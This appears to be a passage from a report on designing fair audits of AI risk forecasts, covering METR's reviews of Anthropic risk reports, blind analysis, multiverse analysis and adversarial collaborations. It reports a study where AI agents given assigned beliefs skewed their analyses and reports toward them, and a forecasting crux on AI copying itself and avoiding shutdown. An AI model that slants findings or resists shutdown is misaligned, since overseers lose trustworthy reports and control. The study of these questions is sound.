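| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Agreed | Anthropic's report didn't contain enough evidence |
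| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment is low | Agreed, as a best guess | Mainly because the models had limited abilities |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low | Agreed | The models may have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. An audit should record both whether the conclusion was correct and whether the report's evidence supported it, because a company that reaches a correct conclusion from poor evidence may reach a wrong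 one next time.

For the November review, Anthropic gave METR much more information, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold at which Anthropic wanted an early warning. If they had, Anthropic was right about the risk but underestimated the models' ability. Anthropic had also changed this threshold since its previous report, so an auditor should grade the models against the version in force at the time and check whether the result would have been different under the old one.

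Four agreements are less reassuring than they look because at least three of them rest wholly or partly on what the models couldn't yet do, which makes them closer to one finding repeated than to four independent ones. That reason also gets weaker as models become more capable. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can hardly distinguish one model from the next.

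A later auditor could check the October verdict by retesting the July models with newer tools and looking for serious incidents from before July 15 that nobody had discovered when Anthropic wrote its report. The fourth Claude incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

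## What sponsor, auditor and critics should fix in advance

An audit involves dozens of decisions that could reasonably go another way, such as which version of a company's risk threshold to apply or how late a forecast can come true and still count as correct. An auditor who already knows the results can settle each one in favour of the expected answer without noticing. Scientists have the same problem and have developed several ways to make such decisions before anyone knows how they will affect the result.

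### Preregistration and registered reports

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes the question, sample and analysis plan before seeing any results. For a registered report, a journal reviews this plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, which could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that 96% of psychologists' other hypotheses are correct.

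Preregistration protects a retrospective audit only partly, because most of the outcomes are public before anyone writes the plan. It stops the auditor from changing the rules later, but not from writing rules that suit a known result. For example, someone who knows that AI beat expectations on benchmarks can write a plan that counts mostly benchmarks. People who expect different answers therefore need to write the plan together, unless the audit is of forecasts that haven't come due yet.

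### Blind analysis

Even a good plan leaves some decisions open, because real data contain surprises. *Blind analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) describes how particle physicists and cosmologists handle this. Before the analysis, somebody alters the data in a way the analysts don't know, for example by adding a hidden number to every measurement or scrambling the labels. The analysts look for errors and decide what to exclude while the true result is hidden, then reveal it and publish what they find. Without blinding, people tend to search hard for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop searching when it looks right.

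Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) ran an experiment with 120 teams, some of which preregistered their analysis while the others developed it on altered data. The teams that used altered data departed from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time.

An auditor can hide the direction of error from the analysts by having someone outside the team toss a coin. If it lands heads, that person subtracts every forecast from 100% and reverses every outcome, so a 30% forecast of something that happened becomes a 70% forecast of something that didn't. The analysts might then see that the average error is 15 points, but not whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Topic names also need to be replaced with code letters, because an analyst who knows that benchmark forecasts were mostly too low could work out how the coin landed.

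### Many teams, one dataset

Another approach is to have several teams analyse the same data and compare their results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the records of 2,053 football players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

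The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of their work didn't readily explain the differences. The teams had used 21 different combinations of control variables. So two honest auditors can disagree about AI forecasts even if neither cares what the sponsor thinks, and a sponsor who hires only one of them won't learn whether the other would have disagreed.

Part of the spread may come from the question being too vague. *One data set, many analysts* points out that the question didn't specify which players were of interest or whether to adjust for things like league and position, so the teams may have answered different questions. An audit with several teams needs a more exact question than "Were AI forecasts too high?"

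#### A dispute about bias

Whether researchers' beliefs affect their results is disputed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined 1,253 estimates by 71 teams that all used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. They found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it, and the difference came from how the teams set up their analyses.

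Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that the result depends on a coding error, which effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted it. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two similar versions. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

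The 81 other versions show that the published verdict depends on a few choices, which readers of the original paper alone could easily have missed. These versions don't prove that beliefs had no effect, because few of the teams opposed immigration and a small sample can miss a real difference.

### Running every defensible analysis

One team can do a similar check by listing the defensible options for every choice and running the analysis with every combination. Statisticians call this a multiverse or specification-curve analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend it to people who can't recruit dozens of teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. The verdict is robust if nearly all the combinations produce it. If it depends on one particular choice, readers can argue about that choice.

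AI has made this much easier, but it has also made it easier to search for a welcome result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they saw more results, and grew again when they chose what to report. On the immigration question, for example, two agents found nearly the same negative relationship. One treated it as evidence against immigration, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The agents also reached opposing conclusions from data from which the researchers had removed any link between immigration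 and attitudes, although that gap was smaller.

The comparison with human researchers in this study relies on the disputed immigration data. The result for AI agents doesn't, because Miao and colleagues assigned the beliefs themselves. Two of their other findings matter for audits:

- Reviewing the final report isn't enough. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 reported analyses, and most human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 they checked.
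- Fixing the question isn't enough either. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers specified in advance exactly which quantity the agents had to estimate.

For about $100, Miao and colleagues used agents to map 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The direction of the effect depended most on whether the analysis used the number of immigrants already in a country or the number arriving. The paper's "m-value" measures how unusual a result is. It is twice the share of defensible analyses with results at least as extreme on the same side. One human team's strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03.

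The range of results depends on which AI agents do the analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) therefore varies both the underlying model and the analyst's assigned outlook, and an auditor could similarly use models from several developers.

### Working with people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a study's likely result design it together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation.

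The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and suggested cruxes. The project collected about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four.

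To measure a crux, the researchers asked each person how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe if it happened. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might give a reassuring discovery a 20% chance. The discovery would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is still 25%, as it must be if their beliefs are consistent. If both sides give "yes" the same chance, neither can expect the answer to narrow the gap between them on average. A good crux is therefore usually a question whose answer the two sides predict differently.

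One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

The discussions changed the estimates little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI, not the sceptics' arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments, so lack of effort doesn't explain the small change well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from an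 earlier tournament after four months of discussion.

The set-up may also have favoured one side. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants and the background reading for the sceptics. There is no sign that this changed the sceptics' views, but in an audit each camp should choose the readings that represent its views.

Participants in other adversarial collaborations seldom adopt their opponent's view either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About a third said somebody had changed their mind, but no one said the results favoured the opponent. Most found the work harder than usual and the result better, and 27 said they would do it again. All had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey probably missed the worst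 experiences. They recommended a neutral arbiter and a written agreement before the study starts.

Adversaries can agree on a fair test without agreeing on the answer. In an adversarial collaboration on the rigidity of political beliefs, Bowes and colleagues (2025) preregistered two studies with 6,181 people to test three rival hypotheses. In an audit, the sponsor, auditor and critics most need to agree on the question and the rules.

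### A protocol, with a small audit as the example

This invented example combines these methods. A foundation that funds an early-warning programme for AI risks suspects that forecasters exaggerated. It orders an audit of forecasts published between 2022 and 2024 that came due by the end of 2026. Payment and publication follow the terms described earlier.

#### The sponsor's prior and the decisions

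The foundation starts by publishing its prior as numbers, along with what it will do after each finding. Critics who expect the opposite result publish theirs too:

| The forecasts were | Foundation's prior | Critics' prior | What the foundation will do if the audit finds this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high, by at least 10 points | 70% | 20% | Cut the programme's budget by a third |
| Within 10 points | 10% | 20% | Keep the budget and repeat the audit in two years |
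| Too low, by at least 10 points | 20% | 60% | Double the budget |

The last column stops the foundation from deciding afterwards that an unwelcome finding was irrelevant. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. If the foundation would do the same thing after every finding, it has little reason to pay for the audit.

#### The question, the frame and the criteria

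The foundation, its critics and the auditor next write the question and the search rules together, and an arbiter whom both sides accept settles disputes. The search finds 240 forecasts, of which 150 are about benchmarks, 60 about deployment and 30 about harm. The auditor will grade 20 randomly drawn forecasts from each topic. For the main result, the auditor will weight each topic by its share of the 240, because the question is about all the forecasts.

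Before the draw, the sponsor, auditor and critics fix the grading criteria, the probabilities that words like "likely" stand for, the allowance for late events and the 10-point threshold. They also write the headline sentence, with a blank for the number and "high" and "low" side by side. The auditor publishes all of this with a date.

#### The reversal test

The next step is this report's own proposal, not an established method. The auditor runs the whole procedure twice on mock data, once with forecasts that were too low and once with forecasts that were too high by the same amounts. If the procedure is fair, the second verdict should be the opposite of the first and equally strong.

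To reverse the error in the mock data, the auditor has to change both the outcomes and the probabilities. Suppose 20 events are each forecast at 30% and 12 happen, so the forecasts are 30 points too low. If the auditor swaps only the outcomes, eight events happen and the forecasts are still ten points too low. Changing the probabilities to 70% as well makes the forecasts 30 points too high. For numerical forecasts, an outcome of twice the forecast becomes half the forecast. An auditor who measures numerical errors as plain differences will fail this test, which is useful to know before the real data arrive.

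The test should cover the people as well as the arithmetic. Different graders and writers get the two versions, since anyone who saw both would notice the trick. The auditor compares how many forecasts the graders threw out as unclear and how the writers worded the conclusion. In the example, one writer reports that forecasters "consistently exaggerated", while the other, with a mirror-image result, calls the evidence "mixed". The arbiter therefore requires everyone to use the prepared headline.

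There is some evidence that people do this. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which researchers reviewed studies that were identical except for the conclusion. In one, left-leaning psychologists rated a manuscript higher if its conclusion was that student activists had higher well-being than other students. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated a study's design higher when its conclusion fit left-liberal views.

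A third mock dataset should not lean either way, because a procedure might correctly reverse its conclusion when the data's lean is reversed and still find a direction in pure noise, as the AI agents did.

An audit can pass the test and still be unfair. Both versions use the same sampling frame, so the test can't detect a biased choice of forecasts. People may also be more careful with mock data than with real forecasts they have strong opinions about.

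#### Two teams and a list of deviations

Two teams now grade the 60 real forecasts separately, using the blind grading described earlier. The analysts work on data with the direction hidden by a coin toss, and everybody logs each analysis they run. After both teams have submitted their work, the arbiter reveals how the coin landed. One team's results are:

| Topic | Forecasts in the frame | Mean forecast | Events that happened | Signed error |
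|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 150 | 40% | 14 of 20 | −0.30 |
| Deployment | 60 | 50% | 8 of 20 | +0.10 |
| Harm | 30 | 20% | 3 of 20 | +0.05 |
| All, weighted by the frame | 240 | | | −0.16 |

The other team judged that 13 of the benchmark events had happened, so its overall error is about −0.13. By the agreed threshold, both teams find that the forecasts were too low. The auditor lists one deviation from the plan. A website had reworded two forecasts after publication, so the teams used archived copies. The verdict is the same with either wording.

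The auditor then varies four choices with two options each: whose grades to use, how to weight the topics, what "likely" means, and whether slightly late events count. The forecasts come out too low in all eight analyses that weight topics by the frame, but there is no clear direction in the eight that weight topics equally, because the first team's error shrinks to −0.05. The report has to state next to the headline that the verdict depends only on the weights.

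Before the audit, simulations can show how often this plan would report "too low" depending on whether the forecasts were really too high, too low or leaned neither way. Suppose that, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 between outcomes on the same topic, the rates are 2% if the forecasts were too high, 20% if they leaned neither way and 65% if they were too low. If the audit then reports "too low", the foundation's belief that the forecasts were too high should fall from 70% to about 9%, and the critics' from 20% to about 1%. That would narrow the gap between them from 50 points to about eight. The participants in the AI risk project had no outcomes of this kind to learn from.

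### Objections

**A plan can lock in a bad question**, as it did in the example. The foundation tied the budget of an early-warning programme to a figure that consists mostly of benchmark forecasts. The programme is about harm, where forecasters expected four events out of 20 and three happened, which is almost no evidence either way. The headline figure would be a poor reason to double the budget. The foundation should be free to depart from its published decision if it explains why, and the auditor should be free to add unplanned analyses if the report labels them. Readers can then judge whether the explanation is reasonable or the sponsor just disliked the answer.

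Critics can obstruct an audit, for example by disputing every definition until the money runs out. A deadline helps. Once it passes, the arbiter decides and the auditor prints the critics' objections. If the critics leave, the audit can continue, but the auditor has to report that they left and why. Critics who cooperate can cause a different problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral points. The two camps in an AI audit might agree to grade only exam scores because those are easy to settle, even though they disagree about harm. Each camp should therefore name one topic that the audit has to cover.

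Publishing the prior can also influence the auditor, who learns what the client hopes to hear. The experiment with AI agents makes this a serious worry, since a short statement of belief was enough to change their conclusions. However, the agents were assigned those beliefs as their own, not told that a client held them, and the evidence on human analysts is mixed. The foundation could avoid the risk by giving its numbers to the arbiter in a sealed file and publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that doesn't reveal the numbers but can later be used to prove that nobody changed the file. If the sponsor's position is already public, hiding the numbers achieves little, and it is better to publish them beside the critics' and keep both from the graders.

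The full protocol is also expensive. The red-card project took 20 months, and the one on AI risk occupied 22 people for eight weeks.

### A version for a small budget

A sponsor with a few thousand dollars can keep most of the protection by shrinking each step:

1. The sponsor writes down its probabilities and what each finding would change.
2. One critic who expects the opposite result gets a week to amend the question and the list of sources.
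3. The auditor posts a dated plan of two pages, then draws 40 forecasts at random.
4. Two volunteers draft a conclusion from ten mock forecasts, one from the original and one from the mirror image.
5. Two graders with opposite expectations judge all 40 forecasts separately. At half an hour per forecast, this takes 40 hours in total.
6. The auditor picks the three most debatable choices, gives each two options, and publishes all eight results with a list of deviations.

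This version drops the second team and the arbiter, so nobody independent checks the search for forecasts or settles disputes. The small sample of 40 forecasts is a bigger limitation. If the forecasts are near 50% and outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the average signed error has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the audit could reliably detect only a very large lean in the forecasts.
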